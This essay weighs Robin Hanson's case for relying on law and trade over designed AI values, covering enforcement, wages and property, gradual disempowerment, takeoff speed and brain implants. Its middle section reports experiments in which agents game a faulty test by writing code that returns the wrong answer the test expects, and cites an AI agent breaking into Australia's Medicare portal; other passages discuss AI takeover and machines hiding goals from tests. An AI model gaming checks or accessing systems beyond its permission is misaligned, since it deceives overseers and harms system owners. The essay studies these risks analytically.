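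Stronger machines would need a further reason to enforce the law on behalf of humans. Humans could hire machines as guards, but guards strong enough to protect a fortune can also take it. Roman emperors had this problem with the Praetorian Guard, which murdered one of them in 193 and auctioned the throne. Several guards could watch one another, but they could also agree to split the money. The guards might refrain because robbing their employer would make their own property less secure, or because somebody had designed them to care about the employer or the law. So Sotala and Yampolskiy are right about human safety unless Hanson's argument about property works, and that argument depends on machines being unable to exclude humans without much harm to themselves.

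Designing AI values also has an enforcement problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy say making some AIs safe is not enough, since a careful developer does nothing to stop a careless one. Any proposal must either make nearly all powerful AIs safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing serious harm. People who want Friendly AI therefore need effective laws too, unless they expect a friendly machine to become strong enough to restrain all the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Anders Sandberg's view that legal and economic controls would be inadequate alone but would make a wider strategy more robust. They still put safe design first, partly because the right design, unlike integration, could succeed even in a fast takeoff.

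### Obedience as a designed value

A defender of Hanson might accept that someone has to design a value into the machines and argue that obedience to law is much easier to design in than human values as a whole. This concedes the design test but might be a better version of value design. Legislators have already written the laws down, and courts have applied them to millions of cases. People who disagree deeply about what makes life good can live under the same criminal code, so the designers would not have to settle that question.

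Mistakes about law might also do less harm than mistakes about values. A machine that misunderstood copyright but never killed anyone or took anyone's house would be tolerable. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine that lacks only the value of novelty ruins the future. But some mistakes about law would be just as bad. Even if a machine obeyed every statute, its obedience would not help humans if it did not count them as legal persons.

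Written law is also less complete than it appears. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economist James Miller, who points out that legislators cannot foresee every case and that people's sense of what counts as murder "goes beyond anything we can commit to paper". Judges fill the gaps with common sense. Getting a machine to understand the law in this way is less of an obstacle than when Miller wrote, because today's language models can read statutes and judgments and often give a sensible account of what a court would decide. It is harder to make a machine want to apply the law as a fair judge would when it could get more of what it wants by exploiting a gap.

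The law can change as well. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) expects AI agents to become subjects of law in practice, to use contracts and courts for their own purposes, and to carry out legal functions. A machine that obeys whatever law is in force would have good reason to influence the law, and if machines wrote and interpreted it, obedience would no longer protect humans from them. Designers could instead fix a few rules permanently, such as a ban on taking people's property without consent. They would then have to decide what counts as consent when a machine can persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and whether uploads and merged minds count as people. Obedience to law is probably still easier to specify than human values, but it is much harder to specify than a list of statutes, because the machine has to interpret the statutes in good faith.

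### How current agents treat rules

Companies already give AI agents written rules, so there is some evidence about how well agents keep them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

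Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

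Enforcement only partly deterred cheating. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated, nearly always after seeing it labelled as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

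Vaid also put a single cheat into networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those who had not.

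These agents owned nothing and had no future business with anyone they might cheat, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether a machine with a fortune to lose would respect property, which is the case Hanson cares about. They do show that most of the models Vaid tested did not reliably obey a rule in their own instructions and responded more to what the system let others do. Machines could similarly stop respecting human property if they saw one theft go unpunished, though a faulty programming test is very different from a revolution. The same tendency might also help sustain a good convention.

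One model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved differently and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain the difference between models. If so, this is some evidence that developers can train an AI to keep a rule under pressure, which supports designed obedience rather than Hanson's original argument. The ranking of models may not be stable, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. A superintelligence that only wanted to seem law-abiding would also report the faulty test, so good results of this kind are weaker evidence about such a machine than bad results are about present ones.

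Agents have also broken into systems outside the laboratory. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed this in September and said he believed the agent had not accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Officials were furious that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the incident (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 2026). Emails and texts also revealed delays and worries in Canberra (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

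The agent behind the break-in may not have wanted to break the law or known that it was doing so. A superintelligence would know the law, so whether it obeyed would depend on its goals and the consequences it expected. The incident is better evidence about enforcement. The agent had no money for a court to take and no reputation of its own to protect, so Albanese complained to Sam Altman. Hanson's later proposal for liability would work in roughly the same way, with the law pressing the maker to control the machine. This requires the maker to notice what its machine has done and tell the victim. OpenAI took months to do so with an agent far short of superintelligence, and a more capable one might have left no evidence.

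## Whether trade and property would sustain humans

If machines keep the law, so that they honour every contract and nobody takes a human's life or property by force, humans can support themselves by selling their work or living on what they own. Hanson's argument relied mostly on work in the early era of robots and on property in the later era. Either could fail to keep people alive even if nobody committed a crime.

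### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect humans to keep earning a living often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 100 units of food or 100 computer chips, while a human can make either 1 unit of food or half a chip. The machine is 100 times as productive at growing food and 200 times as productive at making chips. But the machine gives up one chip for each unit of food it grows, while the human gives up only half a chip.

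Both therefore gain if the human grows food and sells it for between half a chip and one chip. At a price of three quarters of a chip, the human earns a quarter of a chip more than they could have made in the same hour, and the machine gives up a quarter of a chip less than if it had grown the food itself. This works however productive the machine becomes, as long as the human is further behind at one task than at the other.

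The machine gains very little, though. It saves less than half a chip for each hour the human works, and it can make half a chip in 18 seconds.

The human also needs land and energy to stay alive. Suppose a machine could use the same land and energy to make 5 chips an hour. On an open market, the human would have to pay about that much in rent. A human who works eight hours a day earns at most 8 chips but owes about 120 in rent for the full 24 hours. A machine free to take the land would gain 5 chips an hour from it, more than ten times what it gains from trade.

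Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that a human's wage will be enough to live on, or that a machine does better by trading than by taking. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the argument assumes machines will not eliminate humans and trade with better partners instead. Humans do something similar when they clear a forest, and the species in it, to build homes. Laws protecting humans would prevent machines from eliminating them if those laws held, but they would not ensure that the wage was enough to live on.

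*What about the horses* argues that humans could keep earning wages because humans and AIs differ in what they are relatively good at. An extra human can free several AIs to specialise, and humans, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital to become more productive. A reader replies that the number of AIs is not fixed, so the money that keeps a human alive could build and run another AI that does the job better, with money left over. The reply seems right once machines can outperform humans at everything, though the original argument may hold for a good while before that. Machines might also help humans by making clothes and medicine almost free, but they need land and energy themselves, and their demand would raise the price of both.

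### Horses and owners

Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as the internal combustion engine replaced them. Clark observed that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

Horses came through earlier waves of machinery quite well. By 1901 trains had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove factory machines, but horses still pulled ploughs, carts and canal boats, according to the extract from Clark in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. According to a 1915 tractor brochure quoted in *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, farmers would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. But tractors kept improving,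 and engines eventually replaced horses in almost all productive work. Several decades in which workers and machines prosper together are therefore weak evidence that they always will.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled an economy in which computers first take only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages can fall.

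He illustrated this in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) by comparing human tasks to land and mach ​ines' abilities to a rising sea. Mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. So far, most such changes have raised other workers' incomes by more than displaced workers lost. If machines could do every human task, however, most humans could no longer live on their wages. Competition would push a machine's pay down to the cost of a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts of power and a network connection, while a human body at rest uses roughly a hundred watts. Some humans might still earn well by serving or entertaining rich people who prefer human company, but those rich people would need a source of income.

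*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) presents a simplified model in which wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, workers who wait for wages to fall before saving may start too late.

Hanson's answer to the comparison with horses is that humans own capital. In a conversation Bryan Caplan reported in *What the Future Holds*, Hanson agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but said humans would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, so they would consume far more than their wages could buy. Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots," after the economist Julian Simon, who expected people to keep getting richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would keep them poor.

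Property can support people whose work is worth almost nothing, as long as they own some. In the example of the human and the machine, a human who owns two plots of land can live on one and rent the other to a machine for 5 chips an hour, at least five times what they could earn by growing food.

### People without capital

Hanson's own words, which Caplan quotes, were more cautious than Caplan's paraphrase. Hanson said that the humans who are not robots "might well" keep a high average standard of living, but the average could be high even if many people owned nothing.

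Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) asks what would happen to people without property if human labour, like that of horses, became worth less than the cost of keeping the worker alive. They would be legally protected from violence but not guaranteed food. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* recommends that workers own part of the machines that replace them, because ownership largely determines how robots affect most workers. Workers could buy shares while they still earn wages, and Hanson's proposed insurance against sudden job losses would serve much the same purpose. People who already spend everything they earn would need someone else to pay for either.

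Humans would also have to own the right kinds of capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that the industrial revolution created new forms of capital, such as factories and complex supply chains. These earned much more than land did, so industrialists who started with far less soon overtook the landowners. Powerful AI might also create new forms of capital, and people whose savings were in houses or older companies would fall behind. A broad portfolio would help only if the owners of the new capital sold shares in it. Still, the landowners kept their land and the rent from it, so the comparison is a better reason to expect human owners to lose influence than to expect them to starve.

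Governments could tax machines to support everybody who lacks capital. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Moravec's view that taxes could maintain human populations for a long time, but that without them more efficient robots would displace humans. The tax rate would not need to be high if the economy had grown many times over.

This remedy is in some tension with Hanson's scheme, in which machines respect human property because they want their own to be secure. Machines might see a heavy tax to support people who own nothing as the first step toward seizing their property. Democracies tax the rich today without driving them to revolt, so a moderate tax could well be safe, but the people it supported would depend on whoever set the rate.

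### Losses that break no law

Owners could lose their property through legal transactions. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that machines much cleverer than humans could sell people addictive substances, or talk them into a series of trades that left them with almost nothing. Each trade would respect people's property rights because they had agreed to it.

People could lose most of their wealth through trades that each look only slightly bad. Someone who loses 1% of their wealth in one bad trade each week loses about 41% of it in a year. Even if the rest earned the 30% annual return from the earlier retirement example, their wealth would shrink by almost a quarter each year, leaving less than a tenth after ten years.

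People could partly protect themselves by making fewer decisions. A trust could hold a person's capital, invest it by a fixed rule and pay out a small part each year, so a machine could talk the person out of that year's payment but not future ones. Courts can also cancel contracts obtained by deceit, but it is less clear what they should do about a machine that tells no lies and is just far more persuasive than any human. People could hire AI advisers to warn them, but a clever adviser could use the same skill to cheat its client.

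Machines might also change what people want. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that mass media already spread ideals that make people unhappy, such as body types that few people have. An AI that understood psychology deeply could spread values that moved power towards AIs, whether or not this was good for humans. For example, people who came to believe that machines deserved their land might willingly give it away.

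The law can take property too. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the British Parliament passed thousands of Acts that turned common land into private farms. Many poor villagers lost the land where they had grazed a cow or gathered firewood, and few of them could vote. Britain kept getting richer, and eventually many of the villagers' descendants did too, but largely because employers still needed workers. After full automation, people who lost their property this way could not count on finding work.

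### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or breaking the law. Their scenario also requires no sudden jump in AI abilities, so it tests Hanson's argument under conditions he thinks likely.

One argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population healthy and reasonably content.

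AI could remove these reasons one at a time. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that refused to automate its army or administration would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to pay less attention to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise pay its citizens less attention. It might also have AI police and soldiers, which would be less likely than human ones to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

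Redistribution solves the economic problem but makes the political one worse. It gives the state a great deal of economic power over citizens who live on its payments and leaves them with little over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because citizens then depend on the government continuing to serve them even though they contribute nothing it needs.

Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to staff its hospitals and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government did not need its people at all.

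Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans may be rich by present standards but control a shrinking share of the economy, and most of its output has nothing to do with them. Hanson expects roughly this and thinks people can live with it. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses stop making resource-intensive goods for human customers. People might have unlimited virtual entertainment but be unable to afford a house.

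Secure property rights would protect some humans, because people who owned land would gain from the same rise in prices that ruined their tenants. Human customers could also be worth serving even if they were a tiny part of the economy, since that depends on how much money a business can make from them, not on their share of world spending. Unless the law changes, absolute disempowerment is therefore mainly a threat to people without capital. But if humans lose their influence over the governments that write property law, owners cannot be sure of keeping what they have.

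Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out the people who would resist. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but not the feedback that would slow it down. People act on what they think is happening. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. It would be very unusual for a society to slide quietly into irrelevance. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to produce political movements and perhaps major conflict before that AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

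This is a good objection to the idea that the process is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of it, and replied that companies which profit from automation would use their money to influence policy and public opinion. Workers can strike while employers still need them, and protesters can hope that soldiers will take their side while the soldiers are still human, so resistance is much more likely to succeed early, when many people may not yet see a reason for it. Jedlička's conflicts would not necessarily help Hanson's case either, since a political upheaval could destroy the property rights his retired humans depend on.

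Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for people who want to design AI values. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough, because every machine could do what its owner asked while humans as a whole lost their influence. Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense might do better, because a machine that cared about people in general would have a reason to oppose this loss of influence instead of contributing to it by only obeying its owner.

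### Trade compared with shared values

Even if everything went as Hanson hoped, machines that wanted what was good for humans would give them far more than machines that merely traded with them. In the example at the start, the human's work is worth at most one chip an hour, so no wage bargain could cover the rent of 5 chips an hour. A machine could make those 5 chips in three minutes. If it cared about the human even slightly, it could pay the rent and spend the other 57 minutes of each hour on its own projects. A machine wholly devoted to human welfare would contribute the full hour.

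This weakens Hanson's claim that people need not care much what robots want if robots get it by trade. The claim is plausible for someone with property, but a person with nothing to sell could live or die depending on whether a machine is slightly kind or indifferent. Early alignment researchers would add that slight kindness is dangerous in a machine with a mistaken idea of what is good for people. A firm law would reduce that danger by stopping the machine from rewiring anybody's brain without consent, so law and designed values may work better together than either does alone.

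An early reply to Hanson made the same comparison but still argued that law deserved more attention. Most people will not have built the machines they live with and will have little way of finding out what those machines value. An inspector can check whether a company gives its staff legally required breaks, but it is nearly impossible to check whether the company's policy on breaks is the best one for everybody. This is a strong reason to want clear laws for machines but a weaker reason to neglect their values, because whether a machine that obeys the law today will still obey it next year depends partly on values that are just as hard to check.

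Under Hanson's approach, humans would have the comfortable place he promised them in *Prefer Law to Values*, and the machines would use everything else as they liked. If they liked paperclips, they could lawfully buy most of the solar system and turn it into paperclips. People who mainly want a good life for themselves and their families might lose little, since a tiny share of so much wealth could be more than they would ever use. People who want the future to contain as much happiness, art or friendship as possible would lose nearly all of what they want. Hanson would answer that nobody knows how to bring about such a future and that trying could go badly wrong. But his approach gives people without property no claim even to the small share, so they would have to rely on the goodwill of machines or other humans.

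## Whether there would be time to merge or adapt

Merger and integration both work best if AI improves gradually and many groups control it. People who hope to keep up with AI by merging with it need the technology to do so before separate AI far surpasses them. Hanson's reliance on law requires that no machine be able to overpower all the others, because nobody could make such a machine obey. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that integration requires a slow takeoff, since a small group of AIs that quickly took control of the world would end any gradual scheme.

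How quickly superintelligence arrives and how many projects reach it are separate conditions. If a single government project took thirty years and kept the technology to itself, people would have plenty of time for the brain surgery needed to merge with AI, but nobody could enforce the law against the project's machine. If a dozen companies got there together in six months, their machines could police one another, but hardly any humans would have merged.

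### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, in the blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden growth in power. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and both wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

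Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools that help it make better tools, and keeps the best ones to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968. The team never came close to taking over anything, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

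Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not made his engineers much faster at inventing the next tools. Similarly, natural selection produced human brains, and human brains produced science, but science has hardly changed the design of the brain. He argued that an AI that could rewrite itself would be different, because every part that does the improving would itself be open to improvement.

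A simple equation shows what this could mean. Let y be an AI's ability to improve AI, starting at 1, and suppose it grows at the rate

dy/dt = yᵏ

where k measures how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress. Yudkowsky gave the cases k = 1, which produces ordinary exponential growth, and k = 2, which reaches infinity at time 1. (A real machine would run into physical limits first.) If k is a half, growth keeps slowing in percentage terms.

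| Time | Ability if k = ½ | Ability if k = 1 | Ability if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

The three curves are almost the same at first, so it would be hard to tell early on which one progress was following. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* called the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" the key issue, and k is a crude measure of those returns.

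Hanson did not find the mathematics persuasive. He wrote that anyone can get growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and ignoring everything else, but that in real economies dozens of factors affect one another and the total usually grows exponentially. He calculated that to take over the world in a week, an AI would need to double its capability about sixty times, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by a much faster rise.

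Hanson relied instead on the record of past transitions. The origin of life was extremely unequal, since one form seems to have eliminated every other. The gains from farming and industry spread more widely, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily between competitors. He expected the next transition to resemble those two, though he saw a 25–50% chance that the pattern of past growth would not continue. That much doubt is sensible for a pattern with so few cases. In 2023 he still held that large parts of the world had grown together in earlier transitions, and that no tiny part had suddenly exterminated the rest.

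By the end of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson thought they disagreed mainly about whether AI would improve more through a mind's architecture (its basic design) or its content (everything it has learned). If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, developers can buy, sell and copy the improvements, so it is hard for one project to get far ahead. If a few deep insights into architecture matter most, the team that has them could get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought such insights would matter most. He also thought that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade content, because their thoughts would in effect be in different languages.

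AI has since developed in a way that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky quite expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Modern language models learn nearly everything from raw data, so Yudkowsky was closer on that point. But he expected a well-designed mind to need little data, and these models need enormous amounts of human writing. That fits Hanson's claim that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know. Hanson was also closer about the industry, since leading companies use similar basic designs and make many small improvements, which spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

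### How views of takeoff led to views of values

Hanson described Yudkowsky's reasoning fairly during the debate. If an AI grew from weak to unstoppable mostly by its own efforts, it would need little from anyone else, so only its values could make it treat people as more than raw material. Its behaviour while weak would be little evidence of what it would do once strong, and nobody would have a chance to intervene in between. Someone would therefore have to design its values correctly beforehand.

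If AI grows as industries usually do, there are many more chances to influence it. Developers have to please customers, rivals watch them, and courts can make them pay for damage. Hanson compared AI to pit bulls, which he thought people should be allowed to raise only if they can pay for injuries to neighbours. Insurers who feared large claims would test the machines and slow development where necessary. Competing projects could also buy shares in one another, so that the losers would share in the winner's gains.

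The two views also lead to different opinions of Friendly AI. Making a machine benevolent is a public service if one machine is going to dominate the world anyway. But if no machine otherwise would, a project to build a benevolent one that could is a bid for supreme power, and Hanson warned that many people would treat it as an act of war. Yudkowsky protested that he did not want programmers to impose their values on anybody. The AI he imagined would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background. He may well be sincere, but other countries would have to trust the programmers' stated intentions.

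Hanson pointed out that even in a two-year takeoff, people who noticed the AI after one year would have another year to destroy it, but Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years. Such secrecy is easier to imagine for a small team than for a company that needs a data centre the size of a power station.

### What a slow takeoff would not solve

Yudkowsky's best reply to Hanson was that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep pace with each other than that humans will keep pace with AIs. Even if no single AI outran the others, AIs as a group could become so much faster and stronger than humans that they could easily exclude humans from their legal system. Hanson gave his usual answer, that doing so would endanger the law AIs used among themselves. His case depends on that answer whether takeoff is fast or slow.

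In his later reply to Chalmers, Hanson argued that a date or a speed means little by itself. If a cancer progresses ten times faster than a patient expected, but research progresses a hundred times faster, the patient may be better off. Similarly, he argued, a faster civilisation could still manage its conflicts, provided everything sped up together. That condition would not hold for people who do not merge, because their brains, and the legislatures and courts they run, would stay at roughly their present speed while the machines around them got faster.

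Slow progress makes mistakes easier to correct. Yudkowsky distrusted tests because a weak AI in a laboratory is in a very different position from a powerful one outside it. If each generation of AI were only slightly more capable than the one before, tests on one generation would tell people more about the next. Tests would help less if an AI hid its goals, and they would not prevent value drift.

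Yudkowsky also asked what good things Hanson's future would contain if hardly anybody in it valued them for their own sake. Hanson replied that he was describing the world he expected, not the one he wanted, though it did not seem terrible to him that uploads might mind death less when they had copies. More time would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which futures are worth having.

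### Building a 747 or enlarging a bird

Whether merger could happen in time depends mainly on whether engineers can improve human minds before they build better ones. Yudkowsky thought they could not. In a 2008 chapter on AI risk, he compared improving a human mind to enlarging a living bird or attaching jet engines to it, and building a better mind to building a Boeing 747 from scratch, which he predicted would be easier. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's retelling, the bird must also stay alive and healthy throughout.

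They give two reasons why the comparison might be right. An upload may have to reproduce the brain's low-level details, which takes a lot of computing power, while AI designers can choose methods that run efficiently on the computers they have. Brains also did not evolve to be easy to modify, whereas programmers can hardly manage large software unless they can change it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy counter that copying something can be easier than understanding it. Someone who wants a sturdy house but knows no architecture may do better to copy an existing house than to design a new one. An upload would copy an existing brain in the same way. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, genetic enhancement uses a similar shortcut, because researchers can identify genetic variants associated with higher intelligence and select for them without knowing how they affect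 the brain. The article describes brain emulation as harder and riskier than methods that start from a normal human brain, because engineers would have to get an entire mind working before they could improve it.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that our limited understanding of the brain is a poor reason to think human-level AI is far off, since the key variables seem to be a neural network's size and how long it trains. The largest network at the time was about a thousandth the size of the brain. Companies then built much larger ones and got powerful AI through something like trial and error, without copying the brain or understanding how their own networks work.

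Yudkowsky was therefore right that AI would come first, but the reason should worry him. He had hoped that people would build AI as "the exact application of an exact art", so that they could know what it would do. His bird comparison was also only about whether building AI would be easier than enhancing humans. An enhanced human would at least be familiar, and he has since become much more interested in human enhancement.

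### Brain–computer interfaces in 2026

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a computer cursor by thinking about it and used it to play chess and video games. By January 2026 the company reported 21 people in its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Some have controlled a robotic arm or designed objects on a computer. University researchers have also implanted devices that turn a paralysed person's attempts at speech into words.

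Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second with his cursor, and Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. English carries roughly one bit per letter, or five per word, so we can roughly compare these speeds with those of speech and AI.

| Activity | Approximate bits per second |
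|---|---|
| Implanted speech device at 62 words a minute | 5 |
| Arbaugh moving a cursor | 8 |
| Neuralink engineers using a mouse | 10 |
| Conversation at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| One copy of an AI model writing 50 words a second | 250 |

A brain implant that transmits 8 bits per second can change the life of someone who could not otherwise use a computer. A healthy person would gain nothing from it, since a mouse is at least as fast and does not require surgery. Meanwhile, an AI company can run many thousands of copies of its model at once.

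Better electrodes may not let people communicate with computers much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) compared tasks such as typing, speaking and playing video games and found that people act on only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion. They concluded that the limit is in the brain, not in the fingers or tongue. If they are right, a person with a perfect implant could still tell a computer what they wanted only about as fast as by speaking.

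A defender of merger could answer that a true extension of the brain would exchange signals with many regions at once rather than wait for finished decisions. The two halves of the brain exchange signals this way through about 200 million nerve fibres. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, and in 2025 the company planned to reach 25,000 per implant by 2028. If it met that target and the number kept multiplying at the same rate, an implant would have 200 million electrodes around 2039. The company would also have to work out what the signals meant and build something useful to connect them to, and no implant has yet made anybody more intelligent.

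Musk has long presented Neuralink as a way for humans to keep up with AI, but its near-term plans are mostly medical, including a device to give blind people some vision. At the end of 2025, Musk said the company would begin high-volume production in 2026, with almost fully automated surgery. Sam Altman's company Merge Labs is aiming more directly at merger. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue, and to increase the information that interfaces carry by several orders of magnitude. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors, as a research laboratory without a device ready for patients.

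Kurzweil expected interfaces to begin adding to human thought in the 2030s, and these results don't rule that out. But AI is already far ahead by the measures that matter for merger, so an interface that improved as fast as AI from now on would only keep the gap from widening.

### Enhancement as a way to gain time

Some early alignment researchers valued uploads and enhanced humans because they thought smarter or faster people might work out how to design AI values. They did not expect these people to keep pace with AI forever. Their approach still depends on designing AI values, so it is not a substitute for doing so.

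Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how a team of uploaded researchers might help. A team running 100 times faster than ordinary humans could do 25 years of work in three months, perhaps before anyone else had uploads, so it would feel less pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. Uploads might also be able to control the first powerful AIs for a while. But a team with that advantage could take over a great deal besides AI research, so its members would need to be extremely trustworthy. Research on uploading might also help somebody build AI before the uploads were ready.

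Even people who take these technologies seriously tend to see them as temporary. *SRG 4*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists enhancement, brain–computer interfaces and emulation among the possible routes to superintelligence, and adds that most of them probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually. Hans Moravec thought uploads would have to become radically non-human to compete with AIs that had been digital from the start.

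In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered whether humans should enhance their intelligence before attempting Friendly AI. He doubted one argument for doing so, which was that Friendly AI might require a large team of people with IQs over 200, while ordinary researchers could build unfriendly AI by trial and error. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably solve Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against anyone. If they failed, he expected the reason to be poor philosophical judgment, which a higher IQ might not improve.

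He was more worried that enhancement would help everyone. Smarter people would speed up the economy and science, including work on dangerous AI, and he leaned towards thinking that a slower world had a better chance. Safety researchers would gain an advantage only if they could keep the technology to themselves, which looked very hard to him. He imagined one exception, a treatment with a 10% chance of causing cancer, which a few people devoted to Friendly AI might accept and most other researchers would refuse.

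There now seems to be less time than Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years. MIRI has largely given up hope that researchers will solve alignment at the present pace, and it campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard making humans smarter as one of the more promising things to do during such a ban. Yudkowsky's January 2026 proposal for a hundred cautious uploads has the same background. Older plans expected enhancement to gain time for alignment, but enhancement itself would now need a ban to give it enough time.

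A ban might have to last a long time. Even if parents could select embryos for much higher intelligence next year, the children would not be old enough to do research until the late 2040s. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody has shown that any method can raise their intelligence by a large amount.

### Pace and concentration in late 2026

The AI industry at the end of 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's in one important way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are only some months behind. Those open-weight models are Chinese, so no single government controls all the strongest systems. AI has become powerful over several years in public view, rather than suddenly in one obscure project.

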